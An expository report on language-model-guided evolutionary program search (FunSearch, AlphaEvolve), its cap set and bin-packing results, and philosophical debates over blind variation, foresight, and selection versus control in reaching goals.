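# Language-model-guided evolutionary search and reaching goals without foresight

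## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Language-model-guided evolutionary search finds computer programs that score well on a given test. A language model writes variants of a program, separate software runs and scores each one, and the model builds on the better variants in the next round. Google DeepMind developed the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Both have produced mathematical objects better than any previously known.

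One of those objects is an answer to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid, with three values along each axis, so that no three of them lie on a line (a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other). On a flat three-by-three grid the answer is four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known set had 496. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported that FunSearch had found one with 512. The 496-point set relied on a complicated way of combining cap sets from lower dimensions, and nobody had given FunSearch any such method. It started from a function that assigned every point the same priority, and no component of the system produced a plan for getting from there to a 512-point set.

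The number of attempts alone cannot explain the find. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, point out that the possibilities soon outnumber the atoms in the universe, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space for eight dimensions at around 3 to the power 1,600, a number with 764 digits. Their results took about a million programs drawn from the language model, and only four of 140 runs reached 512. Something narrowed the search enormously. If it was selection among unplanned changes, then reaching a hard goal does not require a planner. If it was knowledge already in the model, or in the set-up that people wrote, the case is much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

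### The parts of the method

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word fragment. It writes by adding each predicted fragment to the text so far and predicting again. Because its training text includes a lot of code, it can also write programs. It chooses each fragment partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. In FunSearch, the model did not change during a run, so any progress was in the programs the run had stored.

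A program is a text of instructions for a computer, so a language model can rewrite it and a computer can run it to find out what it does. A *candidate program* is code proposed as a solution, or as a way of finding one. Each of FunSearch's candidates for the cap set problem was a short function that ranked the points of the grid, rather than a list of 512 points. Fixed, human-written code then added points to the set in order of rank, skipping any that would complete a line.

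The *evaluator* is the code that runs a candidate program and returns a numerical score. For cap sets, it checks that no three chosen points lie on a line and counts the points. The method depends on the fact that many mathematical problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Language models often produce confident nonsense, and the evaluator filters it out without anyone having to read the code.

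The simplest way to use a score is *hill climbing*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with graphs, which are networks of dots joined by edges. In the example, the task is to draw as many edges as possible among 50 dots without making a triangle or a ring of four. Hill climbing starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score rises. It repeats this step until no single change raises the score. If scores are pictured as heights, the procedure always moves uphill and stops at the first top it reaches, which may be much lower than another one nearby.

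An *evolutionary algorithm* climbs with many candidates at once. It keeps a population, which in these systems is an *archive* of scored programs. *Variation* produces new candidates from old ones, and *selection* uses the scores to decide which candidates to keep and vary again. Because the archive holds different kinds of programs, including some with mediocre scores, the search can continue when one lineage gets stuck on a small hill, since another may still be climbing.

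Ordinary local search alters the graph itself, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve alter a program that generates the graph or searches for it. Calling a language model takes far more computation than flipping an edge, so these systems can make thousands or even millions of times fewer attempts. Georgiev and colleagues suggest why the method can still work. The best answer to the 50-dot puzzle, a highly regular object called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description in code, while the many irregular graphs on which local search gets stuck may not match any simple program. A search through programs could therefore avoid many of them.

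A chess engine, by contrast, plans ahead. It contains the rules of the game, so it can simulate many moves and replies before making a move. It scores the position at the end of each sequence and plays the first move of the sequence that comes out best against the strongest replies. This is *lookahead*, the use of a model of the problem to simulate sequences of steps and choose among them. An engine can give up its queen because checkmate follows five moves later. A hill climber that scores positions by material would never make that move, because the score drops immediately. An evolutionary algorithm might happen to keep the lower-scoring candidate, but not because of what it will lead to. Lookahead is one form of *foresight*, which loosely means using information about where a step will lead before trying it.

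### From dice to AlphaEvolve

The idea of solving problems by mutation and selection is about as old as computing. In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, working in Germany on problems in fluid dynamics, changed their designs at random and kept the better of the old design and the new one. At first they worked without a computer, throwing dice to choose the mutations. *Genetic programming*, which John Koza and others championed in the early 1990s, applied the same scheme to programs. Koza's programs were trees, and two programs could swap branches to produce new ones.

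Programs were hard to evolve by random mutation because a small change to code often completely alters what it does, whereas a small change to a design usually has little effect on its performance. Researchers also had to specify by hand which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which required expertise in each new domain.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, June 2022) replaced random mutation with a language model. The model had learned from records of edits that human programmers had made to real code, each with a short message describing the change. Given a program and a message asking for, say, a small change, it proposed an edit of the kind a programmer might make. In one test on a short program with five planted bugs, random mutation failed to repair all five in a single step in 100,000 tries, but the language model did. In the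 main experiment, evolution with this model started from one mediocre hand-made design and generated hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the model's training data.

FunSearch followed in December 2023 and applied the approach to open problems in mathematics, using a fast, fairly small model and candidate programs of ten to twenty lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It uses much stronger models, varies whole files of code and needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed.

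Many open versions followed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve, GigaEvo and CodeEvolve among others, and gives a working definition of the family: a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write the changes, and a procedure that picks what feeds the next round. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's published ones on five of nine problems. Singh (2026), in a different paper also called *CodeEvolve*, built a separate system on top of OpenEvolve to speed up business software. That system adds Monte Carlo tree search, a branching search best known from game-playing programs, where it is used to look ahead, so the family is not clearly separate from planning methods.

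Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the AlphaEvolve system's first year, reports that the system is now a regular tool in designing the company's AI chips. Google Cloud also offers it to businesses for their own algorithms.

### The argument

These successes invite an inference about goals and planning. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

- **P1.** FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their relatives reached hard goals.
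- **P2.** They did so by variation and selection.
- **P3.** Neither the variation nor the selection used foresight.
- **C1.** Therefore a system can reach hard goals without foresight.
- **P4.** The conditions that made this possible hold for other goals.
- **C2.** Therefore an AI system's inability to plan does not stop it from reaching those other goals.

C1 is an existence claim, so one clear case would establish it. C2 is a much stronger claim, and it depends almost entirely on P4. It bears on whether anyone can treat an AI system's weak planning as a limit on what the system will bring about.

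P1 is the least disputed. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. It also led to a way of multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications; the previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years. It is less clear how hard the typical goal was. Georgiev and colleagues, who ran the system on 67 problems, think experts using more traditional methods could likely have matched some of its individual improvements.

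P2 is disputed. A language model that can write a good program might do so if asked often enough, with no archive and no feedback. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model the same initial program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. However, Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines match elaborate evolutionary systems. Pelleriti and colleagues think the field has no clear consensus on whether such systems evolve new program structure, better-tuned constants, or recombinations of ideas the model already had.

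The builders of these systems disagree about P3. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model inside FunSearch "does not use much context about the problem" and is best seen as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's mutations intelligent, and attribute them to the logic of the parent programs and to expert advice from the user. Lehman and colleagues had earlier called their own model's edits "intelligent" too. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between the systems. FunSearch gave a modest model little besides earlier programs, while AlphaEvolve can give a far stronger model equations, research papers and the results of past attempts. P3 could therefore be true of FunSearch but not of AlphaEvolve. The answer also depends on what counts as foresight, since a well-informed guess about the next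 edit is very different from a chess engine's calculation.

The step from P3 to C1 assumes that foresight could enter only through variation and selection. But people also choose the problem, write the evaluator and supply the starting program. Novikov and colleagues have the human define "What?" and AlphaEvolve work out "How?", but a good definition of the goal may already contain part of the method for reaching it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that best guided it toward valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare each problem. The amount of human foresight in a result probably varies a lot, and it can't be inferred from a record score.

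P4 faces the widest doubts, several from the systems' own makers. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best on problems with an efficient evaluator, a score that reflects partial improvement, and a small part of the program that one can isolate and vary. They exclude theorem proving because it lacks a rich enough score, which is a limit on this method and not on AI in mathematics generally. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when it has no smooth score to improve. Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, expected the system to apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve through code.

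The slice covers many subjects. Google DeepMind lists gains in DNA sequencing, power grids, quantum circuits and delivery routes. But those gains were in error rates, shares of workable solutions or distances, which are measures a computer can calculate for each candidate. C2 requires P4 to hold for goals that nobody has expressed as such a measure, including goals an AI agent would pursue by acting in the world, where a failed attempt may have worse consequences than wasted computer time.

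## What "blind" and "foresight" mean

P3, the premise that neither the variation nor the selection used foresight, is hard to test while "foresight" is so loosely defined. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over a closely related word, "blind", since 1960, when the American psychologist Donald Campbell published "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". He held that people make discoveries by producing ideas without knowing which will work, testing them, and keeping those that pass.

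### Campbell's claim

*Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes two descriptions of blindness from Campbell. The first is that blind ideas arise independently of the conditions at the time. The second is that the right idea is no more likely to occur at one point in a series of ideas than at another, and no more likely to occur than any particular wrong idea.

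Ideas can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. He counted a systematic search as blind if its order has nothing to do with where the target is, as when someone who has lost a key in a field walks up and down it in strips. A random search can also be well informed and so not very blind, as when the owner draws lots among the five places where they remember stopping. So the randomness in a language model's output does not by itself make its proposals blind.

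Campbell's argument that discovery has to be blind resembles a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. A person who already knows the answer has nothing to discover, and a person who doesn't know it can't aim directly at it. Campbell wrote that real gains came from "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, replies that the argument is true by definition. It rules out certainty about something new but leaves room for good guesses, which can help a search a great deal.

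Campbell knew that people often guess well, and he attributed this to what they had already learned by trial and error, which can let them reject a bad idea before acting on it. He called such knowledge a "vicarious selector" because, as the Principia Cybernetica Web explains, it anticipates selection by the environment. Such selectors build on each other. An animal that can only move finds a wall by bumping into it, one that can see avoids the bump, and one that can think may not need to go and look. On this view, apparent foresight always rests on knowledge gained through earlier blind trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which sides with Campbell, openly presents this as a postulate.

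The postulate may be true, but it gives P3 little support. A taxi driver who learned the city through years of wrong turns is not driving blind today. Kronfeldner makes the same objection, that a blind process lower in the hierarchy does not make the present guesses blind. Language models pose a further problem for the argument because they learned from code that people wrote, and many of those people planned what they were writing. The models' knowledge therefore traces back first to other people's foresight, whatever produced that foresight.

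### Simonton's measure

Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has defended Campbell's theory most often, tried to settle the dispute mathematically. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1.

- *p* is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
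- *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, from 0 for ignorance through about 0.5 for an educated guess to 1 for full expertise.

The sightedness of an idea is then *s* = *puv*, and its creativity is *c* = (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*). A fully sighted idea is the first thing that comes to mind, it works, and the person knew that it would, as when a mathematician applies the formula for quadratic equations. A highly creative idea is also useful, but it was improbable and its success came as a surprise. For a set of *k* ideas, Simonton's 2013 paper takes the average:

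*S* = (1/*k*) Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The probabilities in the set can't add up to more than 1.

Suppose a programmer has three candidate edits for a slow program, A, B and C, and only A will speed it up. Then *u* is 1 for A and 0 for the other two, so B and C add nothing to the sum, which depends only on how the programmer arrives at A.

| The programmer | *p* of A | *v* of A | *s* of A | *c* of A | *S* |
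|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| draws lots among the three | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| has a hunch in favour of A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| always starts with A, for no good reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| knows that A will work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last two programmers behave identically, since both try A first and it works. Simonton classes the one who had no good reason to try A as a lucky guesser, who is blind, and only *v* distinguishes that case from expertise. This makes the measure hard to apply to a language model. One can estimate *p* by asking for many proposals, and the evaluator supplies *u*, but a log of proposals and scores doesn't include *v*. One can test for *v* indirectly by changing the problem so that B is the right edit, because a programmer who always starts with A will still try A first.

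The formulas have other oddities. The programmer who knows the answer should count as perfectly sighted, but *S* is only a third because the average includes two edits that this programmer would never write. Simonton treats such a set as having, in effect, one member, which raises *S* to 1. Also, *s* is zero for every useless idea, even one that the person avoids because they know it is useless. Simonton calls this implicit expertise and considers it a trivial kind of sightedness. It is hardly trivial in a search through programs, since almost all possible strings of code are worthless and avoiding them is a large part of the job.

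Simonton's main conclusion is that creativity and sightedness trade off against each other, although an idea can have a little of both (with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, each comes to 0.25). This follows from his definitions, so the novelty of FunSearch's 512-point cap set does not show that the search was blind. The formula implies blindness only if *v* has already been given a low value.

He also proposes looking for two signs of blindness in records of creative work: many useless attempts, and no steady improvement across attempts. Neither sign works well for language models. Even a well-informed guesser will fail many times on a hard problem. When a model answers the same prompt a hundred times, the answers are independent of each other, so they will show no trend however good they are.

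A definition from biology avoids the question of what a machine "knows". The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom both Simonton and Kronfeldner cite, calls a mutation directed if it is more probable than the reverse mutation *because* it leads to higher fitness. Applied to programs, this means that proposals are sighted to the extent that good candidates come up more often because evidence about what works has shaped the proposer. Experiments can test whether the evidence has this effect.

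### Three kinds of foresight

People use "foresight" for at least three different abilities, all of which a chess player may have. The player may know that a move will help because it captures an undefended rook. The player may work through a sequence of moves and replies and find a checkmate at the end. Or an experienced player may feel drawn to a good square without calculating, because similar moves have worked in hundreds of earlier games. This report calls these abilities *one-step prediction*, *lookahead* and *learned habit*.

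One-step prediction reduces the number of trials needed, but on its own it is no better than hill climbing at finding a queen sacrifice. A player can find one by looking ahead, or by learned habit if they have seen the pattern before, so a successful sacrifice doesn't prove that anyone calculated it. Habits tend to fail when a new position only superficially resembles familiar ones.

Random mutation in living things involves none of these abilities. A mutation does not become more likely because the organism would benefit from it. But mutations are not all equally likely. Kronfeldner notes that some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate. Campbell's second description, which seems to require right and wrong trials to be equally probable, is therefore stricter than the biological idea.

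In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a series of creatures increasingly protected from the consequences of bad ideas. Genes fix the behaviour of a *Darwinian* creature, and if the behaviour is bad the creature dies. A *Skinnerian* creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries various actions and repeats those that bring a reward, but each new action still carries the full risk. A *Popperian* creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tries its actions on an inner model of the world, which "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". If it can try sequences of actions in the model, it has lookahead. A *Gregorian* creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses tools from its culture, above all words, and so benefits from other people's trials. A language model has clearly inherited a great deal in this way.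 Whether it also tests ideas on an inner model before writing them down is a separate question.

A chess engine is Popperian, but its lookahead can be made of blind parts. A simple engine lists every legal move in the order the rules generate them, without favouring good moves. It plays well because it tries the moves on an internal board and discards the bad ones. This lookahead is variation and selection, with the trials inside a model. It is only as good as the model. For example, an engine with a wrong rule for castling would plan games that can't happen.

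The same search can therefore count as foresight or not, depending on what it is for. When FunSearch tested a cap set, the evaluator checked the actual points rather than a simulation, so each trial was a real attempt. But if engineers evolve a delivery-routing program in a simulated city and then use the best version in a real one, all the failures happen during the simulation, and the whole search gives the engineers a preview of the real city.

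The purest case of success without foresight is a thought experiment, the Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner asks for heads and flips a coin, it comes up heads. The pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets 99% of the futures in which the coin shows heads and 1% of those in which it shows tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In the story, the owner's mother is inside a burning building. The owner sets the pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky.

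Yudkowsky used the pump to illustrate how much of what people value is left out of a wish, and according to a 2024 note, the example is not about an AI. The pump is useful here because it has no model of gas mains and proposes nothing. Ordinary physics supplies the variation, and the pump discards futures according to how they end. It can pass through stages that look worse, which a hill climber can't. Unlike an evolutionary search, it never builds on an earlier attempt, since every reset returns to the same starting point.

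It can do this because its failed attempts use up no resources. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance would take about a million futures on average, and in Yudkowsky's description the machine breaks down if the wish is too improbable. So C1 is at least coherent, because reaching a hard goal doesn't inherently require a planner. But a real system uses resources on every trial, so it needs some way to limit how many it runs.

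Nobody in the surviving future sees the discarded ones, so to a bystander the gas main explodes at the right moment, as if someone had arranged it. This makes a single success, seen from outside, weak evidence of foresight.

### Selection and control

The pump works because it can discard its failures. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws roughly this distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A *selection process* produces an option, evaluates it and tries again, and only the final choice matters. This is broader than selection in an evolutionary algorithm, since it includes producing the options. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search method that repeatedly alters a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one on the way to a better one. A *control process* gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile steers using its sensors, and each turn changes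 which turns it can still make. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user can find the target by trying different places, and loses almost nothing by guessing wrong.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are selection processes. A bad program gets a low score and doesn't make the next one worse. An AI agent that sends an email or deletes a file is more like the missile, because its mistakes can have lasting effects, so blind guessing suits it much less well.

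Control doesn't always need lookahead. Demski's other examples include a thermostat, which corrects the temperature when it drifts, and plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent internal representation of a target. Frequent feedback can replace much of the planning. This matters for C2 because an agent that gets one attempt and can't plan might still reach a difficult goal by correcting itself along the way.

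If testing an option takes almost no time or other resources, a selection process can test every option and take the best. Demski argues that as the resources needed for a test rise toward infinity, selection turns into control, because the process has to commit to one option without having tried any. Between these extremes, an efficient search must choose which options are worth testing, and it can't get back the time it spends on a poor one. Some algorithms build a model of the *fitness landscape*, the pattern of scores over the possible candidates, and could use it to plan their next trials, so a selection process can contain foresight. Control processes also often contain selection processes. A chess program, for example, controls a game in which it can't take moves back, and it uses a selection process to choose each move.

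Demski is unsure exactly where the line between selection and control runs. One proposal is that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. This fits most of the examples, but it seems to class natural selection as control, though Demski regards it as an obvious selection process. For judging P4, it is probably enough to know whether a failed attempt can be undone and what that requires.

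### Are human ideas blind?

Campbell's critics argue that human hypotheses are directed from the start. Kronfeldner cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who built a computer model of creativity and argued that such a program needs constraints on what it generates. The psychologist Robert Sternberg cited studies in which experts solve problems better than novices, and compared Campbell's theory to a "conventional religious faith".

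Kronfeldner's example is August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both produce the idea and judge it. Variation and selection were *coupled*, meaning that the factors that decided whether the idea survived also made it more likely to occur. On the standard view, this does not happen in biology. Tall trees may favour giraffes with long necks, but they do not make mutations for long necks more frequent.

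One answer from Campbell's defenders is that even a guided idea may be wrong, so it still needs a test. Campbell later suggested the word "unjustified" in place of "blind". Kronfeldner accepts that guided ideas can be wrong but thinks this defense empties the theory of content, since few people would deny it.

Edward Stein and Peter Lipton argued instead that biological variation is guided too. Earlier selection produced the half-wing, which makes some later forms possible and others very unlikely, much as a scientist's existing knowledge does with new hypotheses. Kronfeldner objects that a limit inherited from the past is different from a pull toward what will work. A half-wing narrows the range of forms that can develop, but it does not make useful mutations occur more often, whereas Kekulé's knowledge did raise the chance of a useful idea. This distinction seems right, and it applies directly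 to language models. A model that merely avoids broken code has a narrower range of proposals, while one that leans toward better algorithms also has a pull toward what will work.

A third defence, which Simonton once favoured, is that the blind trials happen in the unconscious, where the mind shuffles ideas and lets only the promising ones reach awareness. There is little evidence for this. In experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues that Kronfeldner describes, sudden insight became more likely when people had first got stuck and then happened to meet a relevant clue. A longer break from the problem did not make it more likely.

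In a later reply, Simonton drops the comparison with evolution. He points out that the philosopher Alexander Bain published a similar theory four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, so Campbell's followers don't have to use the biologists' definition. Kronfeldner had argued that blindness is the absence of direction and so can't come in degrees. Simonton answers that actual blindness does, since a person with 20/250 vision is blinder than one with 20/200. By this point most of the quarrel is about words, as Kronfeldner also thinks. Both sides accept that people guess better than chance and that many of their guesses fail.

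The amount of guidance still matters. The philosopher Amundson argues that selection explains most of the success of science if insightful hypotheses are only slightly more likely to succeed than random ones, but much less of it if they are much more likely to succeed. The same holds for a search that uses a language model. The better the model's proposals are before scoring, the less evidence the search's successes provide about what selection achieves alone.

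### The terms from here on

A scale suits these systems better than a yes-or-no test, so the definitions below side with Simonton on degrees and with Sober on causes.

- *Blind variation* is variation in which a candidate's chance of appearing does not reflect prior knowledge of its worth. It is a matter of degree, and it need not be random.
- *Sightedness* is the opposite: how far prior knowledge of what will work guides the proposals. A proposer can have such knowledge without being able to state it.
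- *Foresight*, the use of information about where a step will lead before trying it, covers one-step prediction, lookahead and learned habit, although a habit carries the information only in a general form, as a record of what similar steps led to before.

With these definitions, P3 contains three separate denials, and evidence against one may not count against the others. If a system has learned habits but no lookahead, P3 is false as written, and the system's successes support only a weaker version of C1, that a system can reach hard goals without lookahead.

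## FunSearch: how it works and what it found

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", is the simpler of Google DeepMind's two systems. The cap set problem illustrates every part of the system, and a reader can check the first steps by hand.

Each point of the grid can be written as a string of *d* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Adding points means adding them digit by digit and keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to all zeros. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line, and so do 01, 12 and 20. A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line.

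### The starting program

People write three functions before a run begins. *Evaluate* is the evaluator. *Solve* is the skeleton, the fixed code that adds points to the set in order of priority. It never removes a point or checks what a choice will rule out later. *Priority* ranks the points by giving each one a number, and it is the only part that evolves.

At the start, the priority function returns the same number for every point, so the order depends on how the code breaks ties. If the code uses dictionary order, then in two dimensions it takes 00 and 01, skips 02 because that would complete a line, takes 10 and 11, and has to skip the rest. That gives four points, which is the maximum.

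In any number of dimensions, this procedure takes exactly the points made of 0s and 1s. No three of them form a line, because three digits that are each 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all the same. The procedure rejects every point containing a 2. Changing all the point's 2s to 0s gives one point, and changing them all to 1s gives another. Both come earlier in dictionary order, so the procedure has already taken them, and they form a line with the original. The result is 2ᵈ points in d dimensions, or 256 in eight, which is the same easy lower bound that appears in the editorial introduction to Tyrrell (2023), *New lower bounds for cap sets*.

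A better priority function changes the order in which the greedy procedure considers points. In three dimensions the constant function gives eight points, but the maximum is nine. A one-line function reaches nine by returning 1 for a point *abc* if *c* equals *a*² + *b*² (again keeping only the remainder) and 0 otherwise. Nine points satisfy the equation and no three of them form a line, so the procedure takes all nine before it considers any others. FunSearch had to find a comparable function for eight dimensions, where nobody knew a suitable equation.

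### One turn of the loop

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe a cycle that many machines run at once.

1. The archive consists of several separate populations, called islands. The system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It names the lower-scoring program "priority_v0" and the higher-scoring one "priority_v1", and puts them in a prompt laid out like the skeleton. The prompt ends with the header of a third function, "priority_v2", which has no body.
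3. The language model continues the text by writing the missing body. The numbering makes the new function look like the next in an improving series.
4. An evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton and scores the resulting set. It discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid set.
5. The surviving programs go into the island their parents came from, and later prompts can draw on them.

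FunSearch used Codey, a Google language model trained further on code. Showing it two programs worked better than showing it one, because the model could combine features of both, but showing it more than two added little benefit. The researchers typically used 15 machines to sample programs from the model and 150 processors to evaluate them, since a single evaluation can take minutes.

FunSearch picks parent programs by their existing scores and their length. No step of the loop looks ahead by simulating where a program might lead after several more edits. This leaves open what the model's own computation contributes when it writes a function.

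### Keeping the population varied

The islands are the first protection against getting stuck at a local optimum. Each starts with a copy of the initial program and evolves separately. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worse half. It then restarts each emptied island with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This discards groups of programs that are hard to improve and gives promising lineages more time.

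Within an island, the system groups programs by *signature*, the list of a program's scores on the test inputs. Suppose the evaluator runs every program in three, four and five dimensions. A program that finds sets of 9, 18 and 40 points has the same average score as one that finds 8, 20 and 39, but the system puts them in different clusters because they probably work differently. A hundred near-copies of one program share a cluster, so they don't crowd out the rest.

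The system then chooses a cluster by the Boltzmann rule, which comes from physics. If cluster *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*), where *T* = *T*₀ (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*)

*n* is the number of programs on the island, and *T*₀ and *N* are constants the researchers set. *T*, the "temperature", controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. If two clusters score 500 and 490, the better one has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 10, and more than 99% at a temperature of 2. The temperature falls as programs are added to the island and returns to *T*₀ after every *N* programs, so each island alternates between trying many clusters and concentrating on the best.

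Finally, the system draws a program from the chosen cluster, with shorter programs more likely.

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this scheme one sudden high score can take more than 99% of the probability, after which the search may stall. The paper's own system borrows FunSearch's set-up but ranks the clusters and gives the top three fixed chances of about 50%, 25% and 13%, however far apart their scores are.

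### The cap set results

The table compares the constant priority function with the best sets known before FunSearch and the best that FunSearch found.

| Dimensions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant priority | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Earlier record | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Mathematicians have proved that the records up to six dimensions are the best possible, so FunSearch could beat only the records in the last two columns, and it beat one of them.

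The winning function bases a point's priority partly on whether the same digit appears at matching distances from the two ends of the string. After reading the code, the researchers wrote an explicit construction of the set by hand. They also noticed a resemblance to the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions from 1973.

FunSearch's 512-point set can be built from the Hill cap, up to a change of coordinates, using a general construction from *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026). The construction replaces two coordinates of a suitably symmetric cap set with four. If the old set has *s* points, *c* of which have zeros in both of those coordinates, the new one has 4(*s* + *c*). For the Hill cap, *s* is 112 and *c* is 16, which gives 512. Holden published this almost three years after FunSearch found the set, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex.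 The set was therefore much closer to known mathematics than the size of the search space suggests, although someone still had to find the construction that connects them.

Mathematicians care even more about how fast the largest cap sets grow. The *capacity* is the number *C* for which the largest cap set in *d* dimensions has roughly *C*ᵈ points when *d* is large. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on *C*, because joining every point of one cap set end to end with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined number of dimensions (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026, *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*). The 256-point set shows that *C* is at least 2. FunSearch's 512-point set gives a lower bound of the eighth root of 512, about 2.181. Tyrrell had already reached 2.2180 by other means, so FunSearch's best-known discovery did not improve the lower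 bound on the capacity.

The better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are instructions for combining small cap sets more efficiently than simply joining them. Like a cap set, an admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Every string has the same number of non-zero digits, and no two strings have them in the same set of places. For any three strings, there must be a position where their digits are either 0, 1 and 2 or two 0s and a non-zero digit. I(12,7) denotes a full set of 12-digit strings with seven non-zero digits each. It has 792 strings, one for each way of choosing the seven places.

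FunSearch evolved a priority function for building these sets, again starting from a constant. It found a full I(12,7), which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program's output and, as they recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), restricted the search to sets that have it. The restricted search found a full I(15,10) with 3,003 strings, which raised the bound to 2.2194, and then a partial set of 237,984 longer strings, which raised it to 2.2202.

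Small increases in the bound matter because it is the base of a power. When d is 1,000, 2.2202ᵈ is about 2.7 times as large as 2.2180ᵈ. *The cap set constant*, an online table of such bounds, lists 2.2101 for 1994 and 2.2173 for 2004, so FunSearch's gain was large by the standards of the field. About four fifths of that gain came after people had narrowed the search.

### Packing bins

FunSearch also worked on a practical problem, *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple, commonly used rules are *first fit*, which picks the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which picks the bin where the item leaves the least space.

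For bin packing, each candidate program gave every bin a priority for the incoming item, and evolution started from the best-fit rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentage of extra bins used above a theoretical minimum for a packer that knows all the items in advance. An online rule generally can't reach that minimum because it must place each item before seeing the next. OR1 and OR4 are the smallest and largest of four standard test sets. The Weibull tests draw item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems.

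| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

For the OR tests, FunSearch evolved its rule only on problems with as many items as those in OR1, but its advantage grew on the larger test problems. Many of the evolved rules put an item in the tightest bin only if it fills that bin almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin where more space will remain. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fit. A person can read the rule and see why it works, and a company can run it without special hardware.

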